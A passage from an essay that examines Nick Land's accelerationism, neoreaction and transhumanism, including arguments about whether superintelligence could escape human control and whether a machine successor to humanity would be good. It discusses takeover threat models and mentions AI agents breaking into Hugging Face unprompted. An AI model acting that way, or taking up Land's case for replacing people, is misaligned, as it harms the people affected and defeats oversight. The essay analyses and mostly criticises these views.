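Land has a point that legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. But governments can move quickly when frightened, as when they closed schools and borders within weeks in March 2020. Land's reply also counts against his own politics, because if there is no time to regulate AI, there is hardly time to replace the world's democracies with thousands of company-states.

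### Hyperstition

Land could also say that writing about the process is part of the process. The CCRU called this hyperstition. O'Sullivan's *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science* quotes the group's definition: an "element of effective culture that makes itself real", a "fictional quantity functional as a time-traveling device", a "coincidence intensifier" and a "call to the Old Ones".

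A hyperstition is a fiction that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. It "travels in time" because a picture of the future changes the present, and so seems to arrange its own past. O'Sullivan treats the coincidences as a secondary effect. The CCRU borrowed the Old Ones, the monstrous gods of Lovecraft's stories, for its own mythology. Left accelerationists such as Williams also wanted to use hyperstition, but O'Sullivan notes that they left out the monsters.

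A prediction that something is inevitable can come true because investors believe it. Suppose a company could build a superintelligence with $100 billion but nothing useful with less. A hundred investors have $1 billion each. They would all make a large profit if the project went ahead, but anyone who paid would lose everything if it fell short, so each will pay only if the other 99 seem likely to. If they all think superintelligence is a fantasy, nobody pays and the company can't build it. If a book convinces them all that superintelligence is inevitable, they pay and the company builds it.

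Something similar happened with computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chip companies came to treat this forecast as a schedule, and each invested to meet it because it expected its rivals to do the same.

Hyperstition gives Land a reason to write only if he gives up the claim that the outcome is inevitable. In the example, nobody would have built the machine without the book. If readers had disbelieved the book, they wouldn't have built the machine either, and their disbelief would have proved correct. Belief also can't make a faulty design work, even if it persuades investors to fund a data centre.

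Land's opponents can use hyperstition too. Governments are more likely to keep to a treaty limiting AI if they expect others to, so a writer who persuades people that a treaty is coming makes one more likely. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*, which finds most of Land's diagnosis convincing, warns of people who "claim it's inevitable to demoralize any opposition". If hyperstition works, such claims help bring about the outcome they predict.

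### Unconditional accelerationism

Around 2016 a group of younger bloggers tried to be accelerationists without campaigning for acceleration. They called themselves unconditional accelerationists because they did not want acceleration to serve either the left or the right. The best known were Vincent Garton, who studied political theory at Cambridge, and Edmund Berger.

They described their position as "antipraxis", praxis being the Marxist term for action guided by theory. Many readers took this to mean that people should do nothing. Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (2020) attributes that advice to Land's "horrorism" instead, and quotes Garton's statement that antipraxis "can hardly mean 'Do nothing'". Garton thought that anyone who asks "What is to be done?" has already assumed that human decisions steer history. His own answers were "Do what thou wilt"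 and "Let go." Someone who agreed with him could still plant trees or start a company, as long as they didn't expect this to direct the course of capitalism.

Berger gave a more definite argument in Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017). He objected only to collective attempts to steer the process, and he recommended exit and trade outside the state's reach. He argued that controlling a system requires being able to observe its parts, and that trade and technology keep adding parts and connections.

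His main evidence comes from the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who built machines called homeostats that kept changing their settings until they reached a balance with one another. Four homeostats with 25 possible states each, all connected to one another, could settle in a couple of seconds. Ashby calculated that a hundred would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Four homeostats have about 390,000 possible combinations of states, while the number for a hundred has 140 digits.

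The result depends on connecting every machine to every other. If the hundred were divided into 25 separate groups of four, each group could still settle in a couple of seconds. Governments simplify problems in a similar way, and they rarely need to plan everything to stop one thing. They banned leaded petrol without having to predict what every driver would do. Berger allowed that a state could make society more manageable by restricting the movement of goods and money and putting roadblocks in the way of technology, but he thought this unlikely. Five years later the United States put up such a roadblock when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

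Another objection, from a reader of Berger's essay, is that if most people give up steering, some smaller group will probably try to steer without telling them. "Let go" may be sensible advice for a blogger, but if the head of an AI company follows it, that decision affects everyone else.

### The argument from competition

The unconditional accelerationists still assume that nobody can stop the process. Land thinks so mainly because he expects those who hold back for the sake of some other value to lose to competitors who don't. In a line from "Will-to-Think" that Palladium quotes, he asks whether minds that deliberately limit their own thinking could ever do better than minds that keep extending it without conditions, and he plainly thinks they couldn't.

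In the interview, Lê makes a stronger version of the argument. He regards the pressure on competing firms to reinvest their profits as a condition of all goal-directed action, so no political movement could really threaten capitalism. Land seems less confident. He complains that free-market economists ignore politics, and says that a theory of capitalism has to explain how it is "able to defend itself politically", which presumably means that it can lose.

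*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) is the best-known account of how competition destroys what people value. Alexander names the process after Moloch, a god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. In one of his examples, which the blog Nintil restates in a reply, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm makes $1,000 a month, but its pollution costs every farm $1 a month, so together they lose everything they make. If every farm uses a filter that costs $300 a month, each makes $700.

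But an owner who disconnects the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution. That farm then makes $999, while the others make $699. Every owner gains by disconnecting, whatever the rest do, so they all disconnect their filters and go back to making nothing. They can see that they would all earn more with the filters on, but none of them can bring that about alone.

Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, underpaid work and the history of farming. He thinks people have kept things they value partly because resources were sometimes plentiful, because physical limits restrict what anyone can give up, and because companies have to please their customers. He expects technology to weaken these protections. For example, employers have to let workers sleep, but they could replace them with machines that don't need to. His forecast is very close to Land's, except that Alexander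 considers the outcome a disaster.

Nintil replies that Alexander is too pessimistic, because people are not completely selfish and usually have to deal with one another again. Suppose the fish farmers agree that if anyone disconnects a filter, everyone else will disconnect theirs for the following month. A cheat gains $299 in the first month and loses $700 in the next. Companies can also stop competing. In March 2000, PayPal and its rival X.com agreed to merge after their staff had been working punishing hours to beat each other.

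These are good reasons to doubt that competition always destroys everything else, but they apply less well to an intelligence explosion. The farmers' threat works only if there is a next month, and it would fail if one month of cheating paid enough to buy the whole lake. Many people fear that the first company or country to achieve an intelligence explosion would be in that position and would never again have to treat its rivals as equals.

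Palladium objects instead that people who devote themselves to advancing intelligence in general also neglect their own interests. If competition favours those who look after themselves, it should eliminate Land's followers before it eliminates selfish people who want to get rich and have children.

### A power that could end the competition

Land calls the forces that reward and punish in this way Gnon, a reversed acronym of "Nature or Nature's God", and thinks people must obey them or perish. Alexander answers that Gnon will destroy the obedient as well. He would rather have a "gardener", a superintelligence with human values that is strong enough to stop the competition. He writes that "we are going to lift something to Heaven", and that it might be Moloch or might be on our side.

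This plan has a serious drawback: it gives its supporters a reason to race, because someone has to build the gardener before a rival builds something worse. According to Palladium, some people at the big AI laboratories think their work will probably kill everyone and that speeding it up is still the best response. A power that can stop all competition might also be a tyrant, and Alexander admits that central control carries the risk of a Stalin.

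A coordinator doesn't have to rule everything, though. On the lake, an inspector who could fine cheats $300 a month would be enough, since cheating earns them only $299. The inspector would need no other power over the farmers. For AI, the equivalent would be an agency that could inspect large data centres in every major country and shut them down. Such an agency would be very hard to set up, but it would need much less power than a world government.

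Land answers that any such power would decay or split. It would decay because, in his view, intelligence degenerates without struggle. He has written that "Capital is essentially capitals, at war", so he would expect a single power to break up into competing parts.

No empire has lasted for ever, which gives Land some support. But most declining empires had neighbours or rebels who grew stronger as the empire weakened. An inspectorate could become fairly stupid and still stop anyone else from building something cleverer. Land also seems unsure that large powers will split without help. A 2017 interview with him, reposted by Synthetic Zero, is titled "The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation", and he would not need to impose fragmentation if it were inevitable.

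Some people take Land's forecast seriously as a warning about AI. They think Land's Pythia, a machine that seeks only power, may be the most stable thing that advanced minds can turn into, and that even a single ruler might contain parts that compete for power. But they think other arrangements could last for an extremely long time. A superintelligence with good values could check itself for changes and restore itself from an earlier copy if something went wrong. They conclude that people should work out how to do this before automating AI research.

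Whether such a ruler would last depends on how its risk of failure changes. If the risk stays at 1 per cent a century, the ruler has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 10,000 years and almost no chance of surviving for a million. But if it learns from experience and halves the risk every century, the total risk stays within 2 per cent however long it rules. So even if everything has some chance of failing, not everything must eventually fail. Nobody knows which of these cases a superintelligence would resemble.

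### Technologies that states have limited

States have sometimes held back a powerful or profitable technology. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in the 1540s, and Japanese armies were soon using them in large numbers. After 1600 the Tokugawa shoguns, who had ended a long period of civil war, restricted gun-making, and Japanese firearms changed little for more than two centuries. The shoguns had ended the competition within Japan but had no control over foreign competitors, and in 1853 American warships arrived that Japan could not resist.

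Nuclear weapons are a more encouraging case. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The existing nuclear powers were much less willing to limit their own arsenals, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 warheads. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

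The most successful agreement is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries have stopped making nearly all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists who monitor the air reported that someone was making one of these chemicals again. Researchers traced much of the new emissions to eastern China, and they soon fell. It helped that chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so obeying the treaty cost them fairly little.

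Limits seem to last when cheating is easy to detect and brings only a small advantage. The advantage from breaking a limit on AI could be enormous, which supports Land's argument. Detection is more promising, because the most advanced systems need huge data centres and only a few companies can make the chips. But better software is estimated to halve the computing needed for training every 4.5 months. At that rate, in three years, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400, which would be much easier to hide from inspectors.

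### What has been tried for AI

In March 2023 thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, but no major laboratory did. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded an AI company the same year, much as one would expect given the argument from competition.

Governments have done more, but mostly for other purposes. America's chip controls show that a state will give up profitable sales for a political aim, though in 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume selling China some chips it had blocked. The controls are also a way to win the competition rather than end it. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of serious harm, but it doesn't limit how capable those models may be. As of late 2026, no major government had set such a limit.

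This record fits Land's forecast, but it is weak evidence that limits are impossible, because governments have hardly tried them. Hearing that limits were hopeless may have discouraged some of the people who could have tried them.

If the United States and China enforced a limit for ten years, while companies in both countries had the means and the motive to break it, that would be strong evidence against inevitability. If one leading company held back for safety and kept its position, that would be weaker evidence. Land could call the ten-year limit a mere delay, but he could say the same after a hundred years. His claim is testable only if he says how long a limit would have to last for him to admit he was wrong.

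His case would be much stronger if the major powers agreed on a limit, inspected one another's data centres and still broke the agreement within a few years. Something like that happened to the naval treaty of 1922, which restricted the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Warships are hard to hide, and the treaty prevented a battleship race for over a decade. But Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the major navies were soon building battleships again.

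## Neoreactionaries who do not welcome superintelligence

Few neoreactionaries besides Land have a reason to want limits on AI to fail. Some would welcome limits, and Yarvin, who founded the school, has argued that superintelligence isn't dangerous enough to need them. Writers often miss this because they group neoreactionaries by their dislike of democracy. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* introduces Land as someone who abhors democracy "Like Curtis Yarvin and other neo-reactionaries". Hui adds Peter Thiel to the group, calling him the king and the other two his knights. All three have lost faith in democracy, but they expect very different things from machines. The Awl is more accurate in treating Yarvin and Land as two poles of the school.

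### Three currents

Land never thought neoreaction was a single doctrine. He divided it into three currents, a scheme he borrowed from Spandrell, the blogger who called Singapore an "IQ shredder". Theonomists are religious traditionalists who want society to live under God's law. Ethno-nationalists want a state for people of one descent. Techno-commercialists, including Land, want inventors and investors to be free to leave any government that holds them back.

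These groups all want to get rid of the Cathedral but agree on little else. According to First Things, Land thinks every camp on the right fears another right-wing camp more than it fears the left. Religious traditionalists see nationalists as racists, nationalists see capitalists as globalists, and capitalists see religious conservatives as collectivists. He found the same quarrels among neoreactionaries and made fun of them in "Trichotomocracy", a satirical plan for a government based on all three currents.

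Most of these people would have no use for an intelligence explosion. A theonomist who believes that God gave human beings a special place in creation would probably regard a machine placed above them as an idol. An ethno-nationalist wants his own people to have descendants, and machines would not be their descendants. He might want a powerful AI as a weapon, but only if it obeyed orders. A techno-commercialist believes that competition produces better companies and better governments, and has no obvious reason to stop the competition when the best competitor isn't human. But most people who favor markets do so because markets benefit people, so to welcome superintelligence Land also had to decide that intelligence matters more than people do.

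His quarrel with the ethno-nationalists went well beyond AI. In "Questions of Identity", a Xenosystems post, he told a white nationalist that "revolutionary populism almost perfectly captures what neoreaction is not", and doubted that Europeans form a single white race. He thinks free markets depend on the cosmopolitan openness to strangers that white nationalists complain about.

### Order and acceleration

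A reactionary in the ordinary sense wants a ruler strong enough to decide which changes to allow. This conflicts with Land's hope for an intelligence explosion that nobody can control, because a king who couldn't shut it down would no longer hold the most power in his kingdom.

Yarvin's company-state has the same difficulty, because the cryptographic locks on its weapons work only if machines follow orders exactly. A superintelligence that chose its own aims could break the chain of command as easily as a disloyal general could.

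Land deals with the problem by giving up on any order above the single state. In "Disintegration" he writes that "there will be no agreement about social ideals", and proposes that people who disagree should live in different places under different governments. Some of these places could even be communist.

Traditionalists could accept this only if their traditions could survive competition. Suppose one small state keeps Sunday as a day of rest while its neighbours work all seven days. Other things being equal, it will produce about 14 per cent less. It might survive that, but if the neighbours put the extra output into self-improving machines, the gap will grow every year. The pious state then needs a power that can slow its neighbours down, which Land's plan rules out.

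### Anissimov and "Monkey Business"

Michael Anissimov argued with Land about this in the early 2010s. He had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, before he became a neoreactionary blogger and monarchist. He held that "the economy should (and must be) subordinated to something beyond itself". Markets supply whatever people will pay for, from insulin to heroin, so a society needs some other standard to judge what is worth producing. Many Christians and socialists would agree with him, though they would choose different standards.

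Land replied in "Monkey Business" by defending the reversal of means and ends. He thinks people would use an economy they controlled to compete for mates and status like other apes, which is the "monkey business" of the title. He adds that capitalism "disguises itself as better monkey business". A man who buys a sports car to impress his neighbours, for example, also pays for better engines and more automated factories. Land is harsher in "Romantic Delusion", where he calls "the organization of society to meet human needs" a "degraded perversion".

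People do spend a great deal on status, but Anissimov wanted the economy to serve something higher than appetite. Land can treat that aim as more monkey business only because he thinks all human purposes grew out of the needs of animals. If they did, so did his own wish for greater intelligence. Land's reply about competition is stronger, because Anissimov would have to explain how an economy that serves God or the nation could compete with economies that serve only growth.

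Land and Anissimov were also repeating their argument about orthogonality, this time about the economy instead of a machine. In "Against Orthogonality", Land names Anissimov as someone who regards intelligence as "an instrument, directed towards the realization of values that originate externally". Anissimov's former colleagues wanted to give a superintelligence good values before it became too powerful to correct. As a monarchist, he wanted to put the economy under a good authority for much the same reason, so he could move from one cause to the other without changing many of his views.

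### Yarvin on superintelligence

Yarvin doubts that anything like Land's Pythia could exist. In *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, written when he was almost fifty (about 2022), he argues that "there is no AI risk because intelligence experiences a curve of diminishing returns", and he advises people who study AI risk to take their grant money to the beach. He thinks that the cleverest people alive are already near the top of the curve, and that an infinitely intelligent machine would be much more useful than they are but wouldn't have the almost magical powers that Yudkowsky fears.

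He argues that a machine can influence people only through messages they would take seriously. A system administrator who finds a strange line of text in a server's records will ignore it, however brilliant its author, because his response depends on his own mind and not the machine's.

Yarvin's other reason is that thinking cannot replace information. He borrows a story from the physicist Richard Feynman in which somebody asks how long the Emperor of China's nose is, although no one has ever seen it. A superintelligence could study DNA evidence and portraits of the emperor's relatives and might guess better than any human, but the emperor's doctor, with a pair of calipers, would always get a more accurate answer.

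LessWrong readers discuss another of his essays in *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?* By their account, Yarvin argues that machines are in the position of slaves because they need people to supply their electricity, whereas people could manage without the machines. He also compares a cat with an IQ of 14, a person with an IQ of 140 and a superintelligence with an IQ of 14,000. The person understands addition much better than the cat, but the "superintelligence does not understand addition much better than you."

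Yarvin is right about the calipers. Many scientific questions need an experiment, and the time experiments take is one of the main limits on an intelligence explosion. But the story only shows that intelligence is weak when it can't get information, and a clever machine would try to contact the doctor.

Messages that people take seriously can also do a lot of damage. In 2015 hackers got into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank by posing as a job applicant in emails to its staff, and a year later they stole $81 million. One of Yarvin's readers mentions Log4Shell, a flaw in a free piece of software that let a stranger take over a server by sending it a suitably worded request. The flaw went unnoticed for years on millions of systems. Yarvin accepts that such flaws must exist, but says that infinite intelligence wouldn't be infinitely better at finding them. But it would only have to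 be better than the people defending the servers. AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

Addition is a convenient example for Yarvin because there is so little left to understand about it. A LessWrong reader counters with protein folding, working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which an AI system solved after people had failed for decades. Diminishing returns to intelligence would not make people safe in a contest with machines, either. Under the chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 91 per cent of the available score, although both know the rules perfectly. Another reader thinks the slavery comparison would hold at first but become less relevant as AI became embedded in the economy and government. By then, switching the machines off might do people a great deal of harm.

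Yarvin ends his essay by arguing that people who want to do good should set up a well-meaning monarchy, because government is the most powerful organisation in any society and every effective large organisation has one person in command. One reader replied that this power also lets government destroy more than any other organisation can. Yarvin thinks worrying about AI distracts people from the question of who should govern, while Land cares about that question mainly because of its consequences for AI.

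### Yarvin on work

By 2026 Yarvin was using AI at work and took it more seriously. In an interview with the podcaster Peter McCormack, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in February, he says he is stopping his company's programmers from writing code by hand. They still design the software, and he still has to "hold Claude's hand" when he tries something new, but problems that used to take a week now take two hours. He thinks progress in AI may well level off. Even so, he compares its effects to the Industrial Revolution's, which destroyed many people's livelihoods early on.

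Yarvin fears that AI will do to every country what oil did to Venezuela. When a country finds oil, a handful of people can produce most of its income, and it becomes cheaper to buy goods from abroad than to make them at home. Employers then have little use for everyone else, so people turn to politics to get money. Economists call this the resource curse. Yarvin concludes that governments should stop trying to maximise national income and instead make sure that "every normal healthy human being in the system is demanded".

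This is much closer to Anissimov than to Land, who looks forward to an economy that doesn't need people. It is also hard to fit into neocameralism. Suppose a worker costs $40,000 a year and a machine could do the same job for $10,000. A company-state that keeps a million such workers employed gives up $30 billion a year. A king who felt responsible for his subjects might accept that loss, but Yarvin's shareholders could dismiss a manager who did, and investors could move their money to a neighbouring state that let the workers go. In 2008 Yarvin had treated unprofitable residents as a minority that his states would have to deal with somehow, but if he is right about AI, most people could become unprofitable.

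### Thiel

Thiel is the best-known backer of neoreactionaries, but his views on AI are hard to classify. His investment firm, Founders Fund, invested in Tlon, which Yarvin co-founded in 2013 to build a network of personal servers called Urbit. In 2016 Yarvin claimed in private that he had been "coaching Thiel", but in 2023 Thiel told Barton Gellman of *The Atlantic* that he didn't think Yarvin's ideas would work. He expected rule by one man to look like Xi Jinping's China or Vladimir Putin's Russia, and doubted that it would even speed up science and technology, the standard by which accelerationists would judge it.

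Thiel's main worry for many years has been stagnation. He argues that progress outside computing has been slow since about 1970. In the late 1970s, for example, Concorde crossed the Atlantic in three and a half hours, and the same trip now takes about seven. He sees AI as one of the few exceptions. But in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he compared its importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s and suggested it might add 1 per cent a year to growth for ten or fifteen years. Over fifteen years that would make the economy about 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise be, far short of an intelligence explosion.

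Douthat also asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes. He went on to talk about transforming human bodies so that people would not have to die. Someone who wants that may not care much whether people keep their present form, but he does want them to continue to exist, so the pause is not good evidence that Thiel secretly agrees with Land.

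Hui describes an essay in which Thiel argued that democracy and equality had left the West open to terrorism, and that the West needed a new political theory to save itself. More recently, Thiel has warned that fear of AI and other dangers could lead people to accept a world government, which he connects with the biblical Antichrist. He would therefore probably oppose an international agency with the power to shut down data centres, but out of fear for human freedom rather than a wish for machines to escape human control.

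### Land after neoreaction

Land has also moved away from neoreaction. His post "Rift Markers" includes a criticism of his own camp, the techno-commercialists, which he seems to have reprinted from a traditionalist reader because he admired it. The critic tells them "you're not reactionaries, not even a little bit", calls them classical liberals of an English kind, and suggests that the two sides "go our separate ways and start plotting against each other". The description fits Land fairly well, except that he is indifferent to whether free markets are good for people.

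Land still admires Yarvin's distinction between ordinary and sovereign property, which he explained to Lê. Ordinary property depends on the permission of a higher authority, so people own their houses only as long as the courts and the police say so. Sovereign property needs nobody's permission because it can defend itself, and Yarvin designed his company-state as an attempt to create it. Land thinks the distinction is as important as Marx's between labour and labour power, and complains that Yarvin has lost sight of its importance. He adds that Yarvin's question is worth more than his answers. Yarvin was looking for a better way to govern a country, while Land wants to know how capital could protect itself, because no government could stop capital that didn't depend on one.

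Since about 2023 religion and numerology have taken up more of Land's attention. *NRx with Cathedral Characteristics*, an essay on Substack, notes that he talks about Gnosticism instead of e/acc in recent interviews. The Gnostics were ancient religious groups who thought an ignorant lesser god had made the material world, and that hidden knowledge could free people from it. Land had already compared the Cathedral to the Gnostics' false god on Xenosystems, and the CCRU had drawn its Kabbalistic diagrams in the 1990s. On the blog he discussed secret number codes in the Hebrew Bible only as a hypothetical, but he now looks for such codes in English.

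His method gives each letter a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and adds them up. Words with the same total are supposed to have a hidden connection. "God" and "tea" both total 53. Matches like this are bound to be common. If 20,000 English words have totals spread over about 200 numbers, each word will match about 100 others on average, so anyone who looks through the matches afterwards will always find some interesting ones.

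None of this makes the arguments about feedback loops and competition stronger or weaker. Religion might supply what those arguments lack, a reason to think that the winner of the competition deserves to win. If a good God governs history, perhaps whatever history produces is good. But Land would then need grounds for believing in such a God, and he has usually written about Gnon as a power that people must obey if they are to survive, not as one that cares about them. The theonomists could not live by this religion, because its only law is whatever happens to succeed.

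Religion might also explain why Land campaigns for something he considers inevitable. He has borrowed the phrase "total depravity" from the Calvinists, who believed that God had already decided whom to save. Many of them still worked extremely hard, and the sociologist Max Weber suggested in 1905 that they sought worldly success as a sign that God had chosen them. Land may likewise write to show which side he is on rather than to change the result, though that would not give anyone else a reason to join him.

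## How this differs from transhumanism

Most neoreactionaries share Land's dislike of democracy but not his hopes for machines. Transhumanists, like Land, expect machines to surpass people, and they see no reason to respect natural limits on human life. But they want people to survive the change and benefit from it, and few of them want to abolish elections.

### Common ground

Land and the transhumanists both talk about a "singularity", the point at which machines become more intelligent than people and nobody can predict what follows. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the term popular in 1993. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end soon afterwards. "Meltdown", which Land read out in 1994, opens by describing the Earth's capture by a "technocapital singularity".

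Transhumanists and accelerationists are both impatient with nature. In *A Letter to Mother Nature* (1999), Max More, the British-born philosopher who led the Extropians in California, thanks nature for turning "simple self-replicating chemicals" into people, then lists amendments to the design, starting with a refusal to put up with ageing and death. Bostrom, also a transhumanist, writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that after Darwin it became plausible to see present-day humanity as "an early phase" of evolution instead of its endpoint, and Land would agree.

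They also came out of the same culture. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, says the Extropians' magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. Goertzel lists the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* among the well-known names behind the movement. The group used "extropy", the opposite of entropy, to mean the growth of order and intelligence. Land later titled a Xenosystems post "Extropy", and in it he says that extropy is "quite simply" what it is for something to work.

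Max More included acceleration in his definition of transhumanism in 1990, twenty years before Noys named accelerationism. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013), he repeats that transhumanists seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form. He adds that life-promoting values should guide the process, which is the only part Land could not accept.

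### Who benefits and who survives

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) is the transhumanists' best-known joint statement. Its 22 authors included More and Bostrom, and the organisation Humanity+ adopted a revised version in 2009. They want technology to serve "the well-being of all sentience", meaning every being that can feel, explicitly including animals and "any future artificial intellects". Transhumanists therefore differ from Land in thinking that progress has to be good for someone, human or not.

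Transhumanists disagree with Land most about human betterment. In a passage that Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) quotes, Lê writes that Land's "unique commitment is not to humanity's betterment" but to an inhuman knowledge of reality. Denyse O'Leary, who wrote the article for a site that defends human exceptionalism, says Lê's essay left her with a more sober view of transhumanism. That is an odd lesson to draw from an essay about Land, given this disagreement.

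Transhumanists also expect individual people to survive. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes a 2006 essay in which Bostrom asks readers to imagine that they have just celebrated their own 170th birthday and feel stronger than ever. In "Transhumanist Values", Bostrom describes the movement's main concerns as longer healthy lives, the end of disease and stronger minds. He mentions superintelligent machines as one of several other themes, whereas they are Land's whole subject.

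Kurzweil comes closer to Land, because he expects people to merge with their machines. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) puts the singularity in 2045 and predicts that tiny devices in the bloodstream will connect brains to computers. Kurzweil expects nearly all of our thinking to become non-biological eventually, but he thinks the result would still be human.

Suppose a woman has surgeons replace 1 per cent of her remaining brain cells with artificial ones every year. After 69 years half of her brain is artificial, and after 300 years about 95 per cent is. If she keeps her memories, friends and sense of humour throughout, Kurzweil can reasonably say that she has survived, and Land can just as reasonably say that nothing human made it out. The important question is whether the machine at the end continues her life or only replaces her, and it is much more likely to continue her life if she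 can stop the process whenever she likes.

Transhumanists rely on the freedom to alter one's body or leave it alone, which they call morphological freedom. Baily and colleagues favour "wide personal choice" about enhancement, and More wants each person to decide how long to live. The newsletter Turing Church reports that More remains dedicated to morphological freedom.

Land's best argument against transhumanism is that competition would make this freedom worthless. If an implant let a lawyer do 40 hours' work in 30, fees would fall by a quarter once most lawyers had it, and a lawyer without it would have to work about 53 hours to earn what 40 used to bring in. Nobody would force her to have the operation, but she would probably have it, and then the next one. Palladium gives a real example of the same drift in a start-up founder who said he was on the side of people against machines, yet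 had put algorithms in charge of important decisions because he thought people were too corruptible.

A transhumanist can rightly answer that people once learned to read under similar pressure and are mostly glad they did, but literate people still made the decisions. Baily and colleagues seem to recognise that individual choice is not enough, since they also ask for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". Land thinks no such order can last, so he expects personal enhancement to be a short stage on the way to machines that no longer contain persons.

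### Whose values, and what politics

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Human values would have to be the starting point, but they could change a great deal, whereas Land tends to describe such plans as fixing our present opinions for ever.

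Yudkowsky once held a position close to Land's. As a teenager in 1996, he declared that reaching the singularity as fast as possible was "the Interim Meaning of Life". He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it. Within a few years he decided this was a mistake, because a superintelligence might have any goal. This idea is known as the orthogonality thesis, and the two men's attitudes to acceleration depend a good deal on whether they accept it.

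Transhumanists have no agreed politics. The Extropians began as libertarians. An early version of More's principles included "Spontaneous Order", the free-market idea that a society can organise itself without a planner. Land would have approved of this principle, but by 1998 More had replaced it with "Open Society" and "Self-Direction", which put more weight on criticism, tolerance and individuals' control of their own lives. In an email headed *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, he accepted that nationalist, racist and collectivist forms of transhumanism seemed possible. He hoped to build a "pro-freedom" kind strong enough not to need such "unsavory" allies.

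Other transhumanists are on the left. The sociologist James Hughes argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) for a democratic transhumanism in which public health systems would make enhancement available to everyone. Baily and colleagues ask for solidarity with people around the world and respect for individual rights. These positions are incompatible with the ranking of people in "Hyper-Racism".

According to Hui, neoreaction extends transhumanism into a political vision of life after the singularity, in which a superintelligence's planning takes precedence over human politics. This description fits few neoreactionaries. Yarvin doubts that superintelligence would be very powerful, and Land hopes for many competing powers with no planner. A superintelligence that governs everyone is closer to the "gardener" that Alexander, a critic of neoreaction, wanted.

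### A universe without people

The deepest disagreement is about value. Land thinks a universe of growing intelligence without people would be better than one that keeps people and stays less intelligent. He hasn't argued for this step by step, but a persuasive case can be made from four premises:

1. The best things in human life, such as understanding, invention and beauty, depend on intelligence.
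2. They would be worth just as much in a mind made of something else.
3. Machines could eventually have far more of them than people can.
4. Keeping people would prevent this.

Our own evolution gives the argument some force. If apes three million years ago had stopped evolution to preserve themselves as they were, there would have been no mathematics, music or kindness to strangers on other continents, and the apes would not have understood what they were giving up. Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, thinks we are now in their position, and that stopping evolution at "the puny human level" would be a "cosmic tragedy".

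But we are not neutral judges of that vote, because we exist only as a result of it. Any successor would be glad it had taken over. If rats had taken over the Earth, clever rats would call it progress. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that humans are the best possible minds, but it doesn't show that whatever replaces us will be better.

Bostrom objects that intelligence may exist without experience. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he imagines an economy of digital minds under intense competition. Owners learn to split a mind into parts, keep those that do useful work and replace the rest with standard components. If feeling anything wastes computing time, competition leads them to remove it. The result is a society of astonishing technology "with nobody there to benefit", which he compares to a Disneyland without children.

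A chess program on an ordinary laptop can already beat the world champion, and hardly anyone thinks it enjoys winning. If a future civilisation consisted of such programs, it might prove every theorem and colonise the galaxy without anyone ever experiencing a good moment.

Land might answer that people overrate consciousness because they happen to have it. This would fit his old remark about sea slugs, but it would damage his own case. Understanding and beauty seem to matter at least partly because somebody experiences them. Without that experience, the first premise has to rest on capability alone, and he would need to explain why more capability is good when nobody benefits from it.

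Nobody knows whether consciousness comes with any sufficiently advanced intelligence. If it does, Bostrom's empty society could never arise. Even someone who shares Land's taste for great minds therefore has a reason to wait and find out. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom pointed out that delay can matter little when the future is long. If a machine civilisation would last a billion years, raising the chance of a worthwhile one by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years.

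Comparing two finished universes also ignores how we would get from one to the other. About eight billion people are alive now. If they all freely decided not to have children, humanity would end in little more than a century and nobody would have to die early. If machines took over the farmland instead, billions would starve. The universe might look the same a million years later, but almost everyone would think something terrible had happened only in the second case, a distinction in which Land shows no interest.

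Nobody would have agreed to it, either. A family may still refuse to let an architect knock down their house, even if the library that replaces it would be worth more to the world. AI companies have directors who can ask for consent, which makes them different from evolution, a change Land could say nobody agreed to. He could say the same of the Industrial Revolution, but a weaver who lost his living to a machine had a fair complaint even though his great-grandchildren were richer.

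### Loyalty to one's own species

A common answer to these objections is that people prefer humanity only because they belong to it, just as racists prefer their own race. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" for this prejudice in 1970, and Peter Singer made it famous in his writing on animals. Singer thinks that pain matters equally whether a human or a pig feels it, so belonging to our species is not by itself a reason for someone's pain to count more.

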